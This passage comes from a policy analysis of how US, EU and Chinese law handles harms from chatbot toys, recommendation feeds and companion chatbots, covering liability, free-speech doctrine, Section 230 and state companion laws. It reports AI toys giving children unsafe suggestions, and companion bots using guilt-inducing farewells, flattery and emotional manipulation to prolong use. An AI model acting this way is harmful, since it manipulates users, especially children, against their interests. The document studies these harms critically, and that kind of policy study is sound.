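Safety tests may not cover what a toy says, even when the law covers the toy. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund tested a handful of toys with built-in chatbots. Some discussed sexually explicit subjects in depth, suggested where a child could find matches or knives, or acted dismayed when the tester said it was time to leave. The sample was too small to show how common the problem is, but it shows that such toys reached the shops. The maker of one, a teddy bear called Kumma, suspended sales after the findings and resumed them later that month, following its own review.

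In the United States, the company will usually decide whether to stop selling such a toy, because the Consumer Product Safety Commission looks only for physical hazards. In *AI Is Getting Physical — and the Law Can’t Keep Up*, Becher (2025) reports AI adviser Neil Sahota's proposal to treat updates as new product releases and require each device to keep a secure record of its decisions. An investigator could use this record to check what a toy had said to a child before and after an update, but it would also preserve the child's private conversations.

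The EU is moving towards testing for psychological harm. A new toy regulation requires manufacturers to consider risks to children's mental health as well as physical dangers, but it doesn't apply until August 2030. The AI Act's high-risk rules, which cover only some toys, apply two years earlier.

### How far liability can close the gap

Unlike the other tools, liability does not need a regulator that understands every new service, because the injured person brings the problem to court and each side hires its own experts. It can also apply to a small companion app that has too few users to meet any regulatory threshold. However, settlements like those in *Garcia* and with TikTok and Snap may keep much of the evidence from the public.

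With product liability, a legislature also does not have to decide in advance which designs are dangerous. If a company knows that it may have to pay millions when a chatbot contributes to a death, it has a reason to look for problems before release. It has much less reason to look for problems that cause each user only a small loss. Suppose each of an app's ten million users loses an hour a year to unwanted use and values that hour at $5. The total loss is $50 million, more than eight times Kaley's award, yet nobody would hire a lawyer over $5. A class action could combine the claims, but only if the law recognised lost time as an injury.

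Court cases also move more slowly than software changes. The four school districts waited 29 months after Kuhl's ruling for the appeals court to confirm that they could not bring their claims. By the time the Raines sued over GPT-4o, OpenAI had released its successor. A judgment about an old model can still compensate a family and discourage similar designs, but it comes too late to protect people who used the model in the meantime.

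Stanger and Schneier propose a broader rule, under which any company that builds or deploys an automated system would be liable for its outputs unless a human adopts them as their own. This would end most of the argument about whether a chatbot is a product. It could also make companies liable for ordinary mistakes in billions of answers, and some would respond by having their systems refuse to discuss medicine or law. A narrower rule, covering only serious injuries that a feasible design change would have prevented, would give companies less reason to do this, but claimants would still have to prove that the design caused the injury.

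## Speech protection and publisher immunity

Two defences can stop an American law or lawsuit before a court considers how much harm a service does. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to regulate speech. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from most liability for what other people post. Companies that run feeds have used both for years, and chatbot companies now rely on the First Amendment too.

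### Levels of scrutiny

A court first asks whether a law restricts expression. A rule against toy batteries that overheat does not, so almost any sensible reason can justify it. If a law does restrict expression, much depends on whether it applies because of a subject or message (content-based) or not (content-neutral).

A law against showing minors long runs of videos about extreme dieting would be content-based, because enforcing it would require checking what the videos were about. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such laws. The state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and few laws pass. A ban on autoplay after midnight would probably be content-neutral, since it would apply to every video. Courts would then apply intermediate scrutiny. The law would have to serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, without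 burdening much more speech than necessary.

Courts apply a more lenient test to laws that require businesses to disclose plain facts. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the disclosure must be reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

### What *Moody* settled and left open

The leading case on feeds is the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large platforms moderate posts. The Texas law barred platforms from removing or demoting a post because of its viewpoint. NetChoice, a trade association, challenged both laws as a whole, so it had to show that a substantial share of the laws' applications were unconstitutional. The Supreme Court sent the cases back to the lower courts because they had considered only the best-known feeds.

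The majority still said that Facebook and YouTube make expressive choices, much as a newspaper editor does, when they use their own content standards to decide what to show in those feeds. Under the First Amendment, Texas could not override those choices to produce what it considered a better balance of opinions.

In a footnote, the Court said it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that the First Amendment might apply differently to such feeds. She also asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which posts those are. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials* notes that four of the nine justices raised the issue.

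A feed that ranked the knife lesson and the car-park quarrel only by predicted watch time would fall within the footnote. Real feeds are harder to classify because a platform typically removes videos that break its rules, then ranks the rest by predicted reactions. A court has to decide whether to judge the feed as a whole or the ranking separately.

### The challenge to California's feed law

That choice decided the first round of the case over SB 976, California's 2024 law on addictive feeds. Besides its parental-consent rule, the law limits a minor's personalised feed to one hour a day by default. From 2027, companies must also assess whether a user is a minor.

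NetChoice had already lost most of an earlier challenge. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld a requirement to make minors' accounts private by default because it passed intermediate scrutiny (JURIST, *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law*). The court blocked a requirement to hide the number of likes and shares, and found the other challenges premature or too dependent on facts (Berg, 2025, *9th Circ. Declines To Block Most Of Social Media Addiction Law*). Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately over their own feeds. Meta (2025) argued in its complaint that its "expressive choices" affect every feed it offers.

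On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila of the federal court in San Jose refused to block the restrictions on feeds. The Next Web's *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* reports that he accepted that moderation can be expressive, because a decision to ban content about self-harm has a "moral valence". He distinguished this from personalisation, where a platform shows someone cat videos because its algorithm predicts she will watch them, not because its managers think cats are good. He called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". *Google, TikTok, Meta lose bid to block California 'addictive feed' law* (Swift, 2026) reports that he also wrote that the companies were not deciding what was interesting but "merely relying on predictive modelling".

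In Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), Mike Masnick objects that Davila based the ruling on a footnote in which the Supreme Court said it was not addressing the issue, and on a question that Barrett asked but did not answer. In his view, the ruling gives a platform the right to block a video but not to recommend one. In *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights* (2026), Calvert argues that programmers make an editorial choice when they decide to show people what they are likely to enjoy, and that the law makes it harder for minors to find lawful videos they want to see.

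Masnick is right that the footnote decides nothing, but that also means the ruling does not contradict *Moody*. Calvert's point is harder to answer, since magazine editors also choose stories they expect readers to like. The best reply is that an editor has at least some idea of what each story says, while a ranking formula can promote a video that nobody at the company has seen. This makes the factors in the formula important. If the company gave extra weight to videos that users later rated highly, it would be making a judgement about what is worth watching. Davila's reasoning therefore gives the least protection to a feed ranked for engagement alone.

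On 21 August, Davila also declined to suspend the law during the companies' appeal. He found that they had not shown "irreparable harm" from complying in the meantime (quoted in MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026)). The companies filed arguments with the Ninth Circuit on 10 September (MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026)), and California replied on 6 October (MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026)). The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet. Davila warned that fuller evidence could show parts of the law to be unconstitutional.

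The same companies sued again on 4 November over AB 1709, California's newer ban on addictive features for under-16s. *California's new teen social media law challenged in court* (Lecher, 2026) reports that they want to block the law before it takes effect in January. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had argued that the law was so broad that it would keep teenagers off social media altogether. The privacy group EPIC, which supports these laws, argues in *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* that the suits mostly repeat arguments Davila rejected. But AB 1709 also covers infinite scroll and autoplay, and the companies have added a Section 230 claim, according to Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*.

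### Section 230 and recommendations

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a man posts a lie about his neighbour on Facebook, she can sue him but not Meta. Without this rule, a platform might have to check every post or remove anything that drew a complaint.

Courts disagree about whether publisher immunity still applies when a platform recommends a post. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Force v. Facebook* (2019) that it does, because recommending other people's posts is part of publishing them. The Fourth Circuit reached a similar result in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). The Supreme Court could have settled the issue in 2023 but declined to.

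*Anderson v. TikTok* reached the opposite result. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after TikTok's feed showed her a video of the "Blackout Challenge", which dares people to make themselves pass out. A lower court dismissed her mother's lawsuit under Section 230. The Third Circuit (2024) revived claims based on the recommendation, reasoning that Section 230 covers other people's speech but not a company's own. The judges concluded that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech because *Moody* had treated curated feeds as the platform's expression.

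One judge on the panel, Paul Matey, offered a different reason. According to National Review, he would have kept TikTok's immunity for hosting the videos but not for recommending ones "it knew could be harmful". That standard would encourage companies to act on warnings, but it might also discourage them from looking for problems.

In *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit* (Goldman, 2024), the law professor Eric Goldman attacked the decision. *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (McBrien, 2024) agrees that Section 230 should not protect TikTok's design but disputes the court's reasoning. That reasoning stretches *Moody*, because the footnote had left open whether a feed based only on behaviour is speech at all.

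A California ruling from March 2026 shows how far apart the courts are. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Facebook's algorithm had spread fraudulent investment advertisements that used their likenesses. Goldman (2026) explains in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the judge dismissed the case because the scammers had written the advertisements and Meta had only supplied neutral tools for spreading them.

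Anderson's lawyers won by arguing that a feed is the company's speech, while California won before Davila by arguing the opposite. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that a company should normally have one defence or the other, Section 230 if the feed merely passes on users' speech or the First Amendment if the feed is the company's own speech. But a company can also do things of its own that express nothing, such as sending notifications at two in the morning, and these fit neither case.

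| How a court sees the recommendation | First Amendment defence against a law | Section 230 defence against a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own expression, as in *Anderson* | Available | Lost |
| Neutral distribution of other people's posts, as in *Suddeth* | Doubtful | Available |
| The company's own conduct, but not expression | Lost | Lost |

Stanger and Schneier want Congress to write into law the least favourable of these views to platforms, by treating any ranking optimised for engagement as the platform's conduct. They would leave moderation protected.

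State courts have already allowed claims about design. In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts rejected Meta's Section 230 defence against the state's case over Instagram's features, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*. A New Mexico judge took a similar view in August. The same month, the federal Ninth Circuit let thousands of addiction claims go ahead in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), but it held only that Meta could not appeal yet, so the company can raise Section 230 again later.

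### Whether a chatbot's answer is speech

The argument for protecting a chatbot's answers has three premises:

1. The company makes expressive choices when it builds the chatbot.
2. Users have a right to receive the answers.
3. Words can count as speech even if no human wrote them.

The argument needs the last premise and at least one of the others, since someone's rights have to be at stake.

Corbin Barthold, of the think tank TechFreedom, defends all three. In *AI and the First Amendment* (2026), he points out that companies select the training data, set the model's goals and decide what it will refuse to answer. The Supreme Court has protected similar control over newspapers, parades and social media. Stanger and Schneier reply that nobody at the company wrote, read or chose a particular answer before the user saw it. They also accuse the companies of changing their story. xAI told a federal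 court in Colorado that every choice in building Grok was expressive, but after Grok praised Hitler, the company blamed a code update.

The strength of a company's claim to speech protection depends on what the law or lawsuit targets. People at Anthropic made a deliberate choice about how Claude should communicate when they told it not to open replies by praising the question, but nobody chose the sentence if Claude gives someone the wrong dose of a medicine. A law forbidding the instruction would therefore restrict the company's expression much more clearly than a lawsuit over the dose.

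Barthold cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) for the right to receive speech. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to request foreign political propaganda before the post office would deliver it. The readers' rights mattered even though the foreign senders had no First Amendment rights, which makes the right to receive speech the most promising basis for protecting chatbots. Stanger and Schneier object that free-speech law relies on more speech to counter bad speech, and so assumes that speaking takes effort and that listeners have attention to spare. Neither assumption holds for a system that can write millions of tailored political messages an hour.

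Their objection is stronger for mass messaging than for a private conversation that the user started. But a right to receive speech does little to protect messages the user is trying to avoid. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, for instance, most people who kept chatting were still trying to say goodbye.

The hardest problem is that AI output has no human author. *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) cites the AI researchers Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and co-authors, who argued in 2021 that a language model's output "is not grounded in communicative intent". Stanger and Schneier conclude that words no person chose are a product. Barthold answers that books and films are products too. Books and films have authors, however, so the comparison does little to resolve the problem.

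His argument about the consequences is better. If chatbots had no speech protection, the government could bar them from discussing Gaza or immigration enforcement. Davila's reasoning need not allow this, even though language models, like video feeds, work by prediction. A chatbot's sentences express ideas that a reader can agree or disagree with, while the order of videos in a feed conveys little beyond what the platform expects the viewer to watch.

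Courts could protect chatbots' speech without making companies immune from lawsuits. Human speakers can be liable for fraud and defamation, and in 2017 a Massachusetts court convicted a young woman of manslaughter for urging her boyfriend, by text and phone, to kill himself. Courts could similarly protect chatbots against political orders and still make companies pay for serious injuries. This would address many of the concerns of both Barthold and his opponents, although judges would have to ensure that large damages awards did not become an indirect form of censorship.

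### What chatbot companies have argued

Character.AI argued in *Garcia* that its users had a right to receive its characters' words. The judge replied that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", and the case settled before the issue was decided. OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defense against the Raine family's claims.

Section 230 comes up much less often in these cases. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI had not used it as a defense, probably because a company would have to show that someone else provided the chatbot's words. According to Reason, Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, says it does not cover chatbots.

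No court appears to have granted Section 230 immunity for text that a company's own chatbot composed. The closest ruling is *Bouck v. Meta*, which the *Suddeth* judge issued on the same day. Investors alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false statements in scam advertisements. The judge refused immunity because the added language was "still the creation of Meta", even though the scammers had supplied the idea. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter call that conclusion unprecedented. In June the judge dismissed the case anyway because federal securities law barred it.

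*Bouck* does not settle whether immunity covers chatbots that search the web. Goldman reads it as denying immunity for new material but not necessarily for text that a model copies word for word. The maker of a chatbot that repeated a false restaurant review exactly might have a defence, but it would be much weaker if the chatbot added that the chef had a criminal record.

A company can also win without immunity. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim over false statements by ChatGPT. The law firm Quinn Emanuel explains that OpenAI's warnings meant no reasonable reader would have taken the statements as fact, and that its efforts to reduce errors showed it had not been negligent.

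### Which rules are most likely to survive

These cases suggest which kinds of rule a legislature could defend most easily.

| Kind of rule | Support | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on collecting and using data | In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law requiring TikTok's sale because of concerns about data collection | In 2011, it struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of prescription records for marketing but allowed other uses |
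| Disclosure of facts | The lenient *Zauderer* test | A duty to explain millions of separate decisions may be too burdensome |
| Design features | The Ninth Circuit upheld private accounts by default | It blocked the duty to hide likes, and the ruling on feeds is under appeal |
| Age limits | In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornography sites | In 2011, it struck down a ban on selling violent video games to minors |
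| Required or forbidden viewpoints | None in these cases | *Moody* |

Limits on data use and simple disclosure rules look safest from legal challenge. A state could probably require a companion app to tell users that it is software, or stop a toymaker from training models on children's recordings. Age limits are easiest to defend for material that minors have no right to see, and much harder to defend for a general chatbot that also helps with homework.

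The wording of a design rule may decide whether it survives a free-speech challenge. A ban on guilt-inducing farewells would be content-based, because an inspector would have to read the messages to find a breach. A rule that an AI companion may send only one reply after a user says goodbye would apply whatever the reply said. It would also stop a "one more thing" hint from restarting the conversation. A court would still ask whether the benefit justified the restriction.

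In *Recommender Systems as Commercial Speech*, West, Novelli and colleagues propose another way to defend rules on feeds. They would treat feeds that companies personalise for profit as commercial speech, a category that includes advertising and that courts protect less than other speech. They compare such a feed to a poetry anthology arranged by the poets' surnames, which conveys no message through its order. The comparison supports Davila's view that ranking is not expressive, but the profit motive is a weaker argument, because newspapers also sell advertising and their articles keep full protection.

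### The European approach

European law treats freedom of expression as a right that governments can restrict for reasons such as protecting children, health or other people's reputations. A restriction needs a legal basis and must be necessary and proportionate. Courts therefore focus less on whether a feed is speech and more on whether the rule meets these conditions. A company could still challenge a decision under the Digital Services Act, for instance by arguing that a less restrictive change to its feed would have been enough.

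Immunity also has more conditions in Europe. Under the Digital Services Act, a company that hosts users' posts can lose its protection if it knows that a post is illegal and does not act promptly. Stanger and Schneier describe a provisional order about AI-generated text that a Munich court issued in May 2026. One of Google's AI search summaries contained a false claim that two publishers were running scams. The court ordered Google to stop showing the summary and refused to treat the company as only a host of other people's information.

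## Laws on companion chatbots and children

American states have begun to regulate companion chatbots by name, despite the risk of free-speech challenges. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states that year. The typical law defines one kind of product and lists what its provider must do, so a breach is often easier to prove than a breach of the general ban on deceptive practices.

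Some of the pressure for these laws comes from bereaved parents. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) describes how Cynthia Montoya approached Colorado legislators after her daughter Juliana, who had started using Character.AI's chatbots at 13, died by suicide in 2023. According to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026), both Republican and Democratic states have passed such laws, and the Trump administration has asked Congress not to override state rules that protect children from chatbots.

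### What counts as a companion chatbot

New York's first companion law, from 2025, covers systems designed to simulate a lasting, human-like relationship. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* lists traits of such systems, including asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue about the user's personal life.

California's SB 243, also from 2025, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like replies and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship over many conversations. Because the definition depends on what the chatbot can do, a company can't avoid the law just by advertising its app as a study aid.

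*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that most of the twelve states with companion laws by September 2026 cover only bots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship with the user. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader and cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction".

| Service | Built to simulate a relationship | Human-like features | Able to sustain a relationship | Simulates conversation |
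|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-speaker assistant | No | Yes, such as a name and a voice | Arguably, if it remembers | Yes |
| Short-video feed | No | No | No | No |
| General chatbot | Usually not | Yes | Arguably, if it remembers | Yes |
| Companion app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Talking toy | Yes, if the maker designs it as a friend | Yes | Arguably, if it remembers | Yes |

General chatbots matter most because people also turn to them for emotional support. A law based on purpose probably doesn't cover them. California's test arguably does, and the broader test does unless an exception applies.

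SB 243 exempts smart speakers that do not "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" or produce replies "likely to elicit emotional responses in the user". To qualify, a product must be a "stand-alone consumer electronic device that functions as a speaker and voice command interface" and act as a voice-activated assistant.

An assistant that only sets timers and plays songs easily fits this description, but one with memory may not. Remembering that Maria's family is vegetarian hardly amounts to a relationship, but a speaker that remembers her mother is ill and asks about her the next evening arguably fails both conditions. A software update could therefore end the exemption without any change to the device itself. The word "stand-alone" is also hard to apply because people can now continue a conversation with some assistants on a phone or a website.

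Even without the exemption, the speaker would still have to meet the main definition to count as a companion chatbot. But the same facts about memory and emotion would help show that it did.

### The duties in twelve states

When Tobey and colleagues compared the twelve laws, the three in New York, California and Hawaii were in force. The other nine start in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users that they are talking to AI. Some require only a notice at the start, while others require reminders, which in New York must appear every three hours. Washington's law also requires providers to stop a chatbot from expressly claiming to be human, whatever the user's age. Several other states require this only for minors.

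All twelve states also require a crisis protocol, a procedure for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and directing the user to help. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require a further response when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis, and Oregon requires providers to base that response on clinical practice. These details matter because safeguards can weaken in a long conversation, as they did in OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o.

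Ten of the laws, all except those of New York and Rhode Island, add duties toward minors. Providers generally have to take reasonable measures to block sexual content, avoid rewards that prolong use, prevent emotional manipulation and give parents controls. Most of these duties apply only when a provider knows or has reason to know that the user is a minor. Tobey and colleagues point out that Connecticut is stricter. A company there may not offer a companion to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A provider with good filters might comply elsewhere but have trouble in Connecticut, since a language model is capable of producing almost any kind of text.

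Several states also prohibit chatbots from posing as licensed mental health professionals. Colorado extends the ban to other professionals, including dietitians and lawyers. These bans address misplaced trust but don't improve the advice, because a chatbot could comply by dropping the title of therapist and still give the same answers.

SB 243 also lets people who suffer an injury sue the company. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the provision drew attention because it could lead to large damages claims.

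### New York's ban on unsafe features

New York's second law, S9051B, prohibits companies from offering twelve categories of "unsafe AI companion features" to anyone under 18. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) and the law firm Fox Rothschild describe most of the categories.

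| What a chatbot may not do with a minor | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Suggest that it is human or has human emotions | "I was sad while you were at school" |
| Imply a personal or professional relationship | "As your coach, I expect more of you" |
| Present a reply as its own opinion or an emotional appeal | "I think your friend was wrong" |
| Flatter the user | "You're the cleverest person I talk to" |
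| Raise feelings without a prompt | "Are you lonely tonight?" |
| Use health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before | Bringing up last week's quarrel with a parent |
| Promote self-harm | Praising a child for cutting herself |
| Encourage secrecy | "Let's keep this between us" |

The law also bars sexually explicit material and designs that let engagement override safety measures, and the attorney general can bar other features by regulation.

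New York's law is broader than its title suggests. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), it covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". This clearly includes ChatGPT, companion apps and the newer talking toys. The law exempts customer service bots and research tools only if they can't discuss anything else, and it separately exempts systems that a business uses internally.

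Smart speakers with generative AI are probably covered too. According to Citizen Portal's summary of the state Assembly debate, the sponsor told members that household products could come under the law if they gained conversational features. The sponsor said coverage depends on who is talking to the device, not who set it up. In a home like Maria's, the company would have to work out whether she or her daughter was speaking. If it could not, it would have to give everyone the child's version.

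The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Levy reports that a court could also order a company to shut down a chatbot or destroy data. The first version of the bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026) in January, would also have let injured people sue and barred chatbots from calling themselves "I". Accounts of the signed law mention neither provision. The flattery rule, however, became stricter. In January it applied only when flattery took priority over the user's safety, and the final rule appears to lack that condition.

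A single reply might count as a violation, because the law refers to features that produce the prohibited behaviour "at any point" in a conversation. Suppose minors in New York receive a million replies a day from one chatbot, and one in 10,000 contains accidental flattery. If a court counted each of those 100 replies separately, the maximum penalty would grow by $2.5 million a day. A court is unlikely to go that far, but a cautious company might still make its chatbot colder or keep minors out.

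Brinsa gives two examples from the Future of Privacy Forum of how hard it is to draw the line. In the first, a chatbot tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that," which may be encouraging her to seek help or flattering her. In the second, a child mentions a peanut allergy one day and asks about a chocolate bar containing peanuts the next. The memory rule might prevent the chatbot from using the earlier conversation to warn her.

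The Business Council (2026), a New York employers' group, argued that the May version of the bill would "effectively ban minors" from useful tools. That seems exaggerated, since a chatbot can explain fractions without flattering a child or remembering last week's conversations. The allergy example is a better objection, but legislators could have met it with a safety exception, as California did in the law it passed a month earlier.

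### California's risk assessments and audits

California's SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, became law in September 2026. From 1 July 2027, a company that lets children use its companion chatbot must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified version. In the text published by CalMatters (2026), these risks include foreseeable physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. The company must explain how it tested for each harm and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds.

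The law also sets defaults for children's accounts, which only a parent can change. Notifications and memory of past conversations are off, with some flexibility on memory for those aged 16 and 17. A session can last up to one hour, and a child can spend up to two hours a day on one company's companion chatbots. The memory limit does not apply to information needed for a child's safety, so a chatbot could still remember a peanut allergy and warn the child about it.

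Companies must take "reasonable measures" against 14 kinds of behaviour, including romantic interest, disproportionate flattery and discouraging a child from taking breaks. A pleading farewell would almost certainly count as discouraging breaks, and the "one more thing" hint might. Unlike in New York, one bad reply wouldn't necessarily break the law if the company had taken sensible precautions. This flexibility makes the law harder to enforce, because a prosecutor has to argue about what was reasonable.

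An independent auditor must then check whether the company complies. The first audit is due by 1 January 2029 or before the chatbot's first public release, whichever is later. A chatbot first released in 2030 would therefore be audited before release, though by an auditor the company pays rather than by a public authority. Further audits are due every two years and before any major change that increases the risk to children.

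Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue don't need an audit until 2032. This saves small firms a considerable expense, but it probably also exempts most dedicated companion apps until then. The law uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, including its exemption for speakers, so makers of speakers that qualify don't have to assess or audit them.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue over breaches of the main safeguards. A claim for emotional harm requires serious distress, and Leo's depression would probably qualify.

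The change from SB 243 to SB 1119 may leave a gap. SB 1119 removes SB 243's special duties towards known minors and sets no later date for their removal, so they appear to end on 1 January 2027, six months before most of the new duties begin.

### China's rules on human-like services

In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft national measures on AI services that simulate human personality and interact emotionally with users. Under the draft, providers would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. A human would have to take over the conversation if a user explicitly spoke of suicide, and minors would need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship. Details may differ in the final version.

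The draft also required companion services to let users leave easily and to stop when asked. This addresses the farewell problem more directly than the American laws and also protects adults. Providers would need a security assessment once they had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, so the requirement would cover fairly small apps. But the draft combined these protections with controls on political content, which American and European courts would not accept. Another country could adopt the exit rule without those controls.

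### Google and the exemptions

American companies have tried to influence which chatbots the state laws cover. NPR reports that the technology industry contributed heavily to many of the bills, and it names Google as a drafter. Some of the bills that became law in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots.

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska in March 2026. All six resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, but five added an exemption for chatbots inside another service, which could have excluded products from Google and Meta. The bills also restricted lawsuits, in the strictest case by leaving enforcement entirely to the attorney general. They applied the extra duties for children only when the company clearly knew a user's age.

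Google publicly supported three of the bills, and its representative proposed changes to Hawaii's bill at a hearing. The company did not answer Transformer's questions about its role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google, said he had not seen a model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". Google's policy paper *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America* calls for federal rules to protect minors, including disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient, a ban on game-like rewards, and a procedure for directing users to help when they ask about self-harm.

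These proposals overlap with the state laws, and companies may suggest wording to legislators, but the exemption for chatbots inside other services is much harder to defend. A child in crisis can type the same sentence into a separate app or a search page. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* reports that Google's AI search features missed clear signs of suicidal thoughts and validated disordered eating in the group's tests. Users can't turn these features off. New York exempts only bots that can't discuss other subjects, which is better because the exemption depends on what a child can talk to the chatbot about, not on where the company has put it.

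The lobbying has had mixed results. Arizona was not among the twelve states with a law by September. According to Tobey and colleagues, Hawaii's final law is the only one of the twelve without exceptions for business or other narrow uses.

### Evidence, age checks and adults

The main advantage of these laws is that states can pass them quickly. Eleven months after California passed SB 243, twelve states had similar laws, while the European Commission had yet to propose its Digital Fairness Act. Because the laws are so new, there is little evidence yet of what they achieve. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that Meta and Character.AI have barred minors from their chatbots. But families were also suing over deaths, so these decisions can't be credited to the new laws alone.

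Starting in July 2027, California will require companies to report how often they refer users to crisis services, but not whether those referrals help. Researchers could learn more by repeating De Freitas and colleagues' test of how chatbots respond when users say goodbye. They could open accounts as fifteen-year-olds in New York and in a state without a similar law, say goodbye a few hundred times before and after 1 January, and compare the replies.

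Legal definitions of companion chatbots have quickly become outdated. In 2025, New York used unprompted questions about feelings to help identify a companion chatbot. A year later, it prohibited chatbots from asking minors such questions and extended its rules to nearly every general chatbot. *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law from the Consumer Federation of America that more than 70 organisations support, treats every chatbot, not only companions, as a product and makes its maker accountable for harm. This would end most disputes about definitions, but it would give companies less specific guidance than a list of duties.

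Protecting only minors also requires identifying them. If an app has a million users and one in ten is under 18, the company may have to check 900,000 adults to find 100,000 minors. To limit the damage to privacy, New York requires companies to offer at least one method that does not rely on government identification and to delete the age data afterwards (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Users still have to trust the company to delete the data, and those who refuse the check get the child's version.

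California relies first on an age range that the phone's operating system or app store supplies, which spares users a separate check for every chatbot. A company can also skip age checks by giving everyone the protections meant for children. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) opposes universal checks and prefers a "child flag" system, in which a device signals to services that its user is a child. These signals collect less data than a face scan or a copy of a passport. They work best when each person has their own device, and do little for a family speaker or a toy that a visiting child picks up.

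Adults, meanwhile, get notices and crisis referrals but few limits on manipulation. Adults may want a flattering companion, and restrictions on what they can hear face greater constitutional difficulties. But in De Freitas and colleagues' farewell experiments, the tactics worked on adults. NPR also describes a lawsuit over Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after developing a relationship with Google's Gemini. Google replied that "AI models are not perfect" and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline, which is the main protection most of the state laws would have given him.

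## Opacity, audits and access to data

Outsiders can't easily check whether a chatbot's crisis referrals help anyone, because the company holds the conversations and decides what to publish about them. Most rules on feeds, assistants and toys are hard to evaluate for the same reason.

### Five sources of opacity

Companies keep ranking formulas, system prompts and test results secret, partly to stop rivals from copying them. Secrecy can also hide embarrassing facts. Legislators can give selected people access to this material without making it public, just as tax inspectors and medicines regulators already read confidential files.

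Even the developers of an AI system can't explain some of its behaviour. Training sets billions of numbers inside a language model, and an engineer can inspect them all without learning why a chatbot called a hopeless restaurant plan brilliant. Researchers can trace some behaviour to particular parts of a model, but developers can't comply with a law that requires them to explain behaviour nobody understands.

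Because feeds are personalised, inspectors have no standard version to examine. Conversations with a companion app are also private, usually for good reason. Even a careful finding may describe a version that the company has already replaced. Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) point out in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* that companies regularly retrain AI systems after release, so audits have to continue while people are using them.

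| Source of opacity | What a law can require | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrecy | Disclosure to regulators, auditors or approved researchers | Little, for those with access |
| Models nobody can fully explain | Tests and records of the results | The reason for a particular answer |
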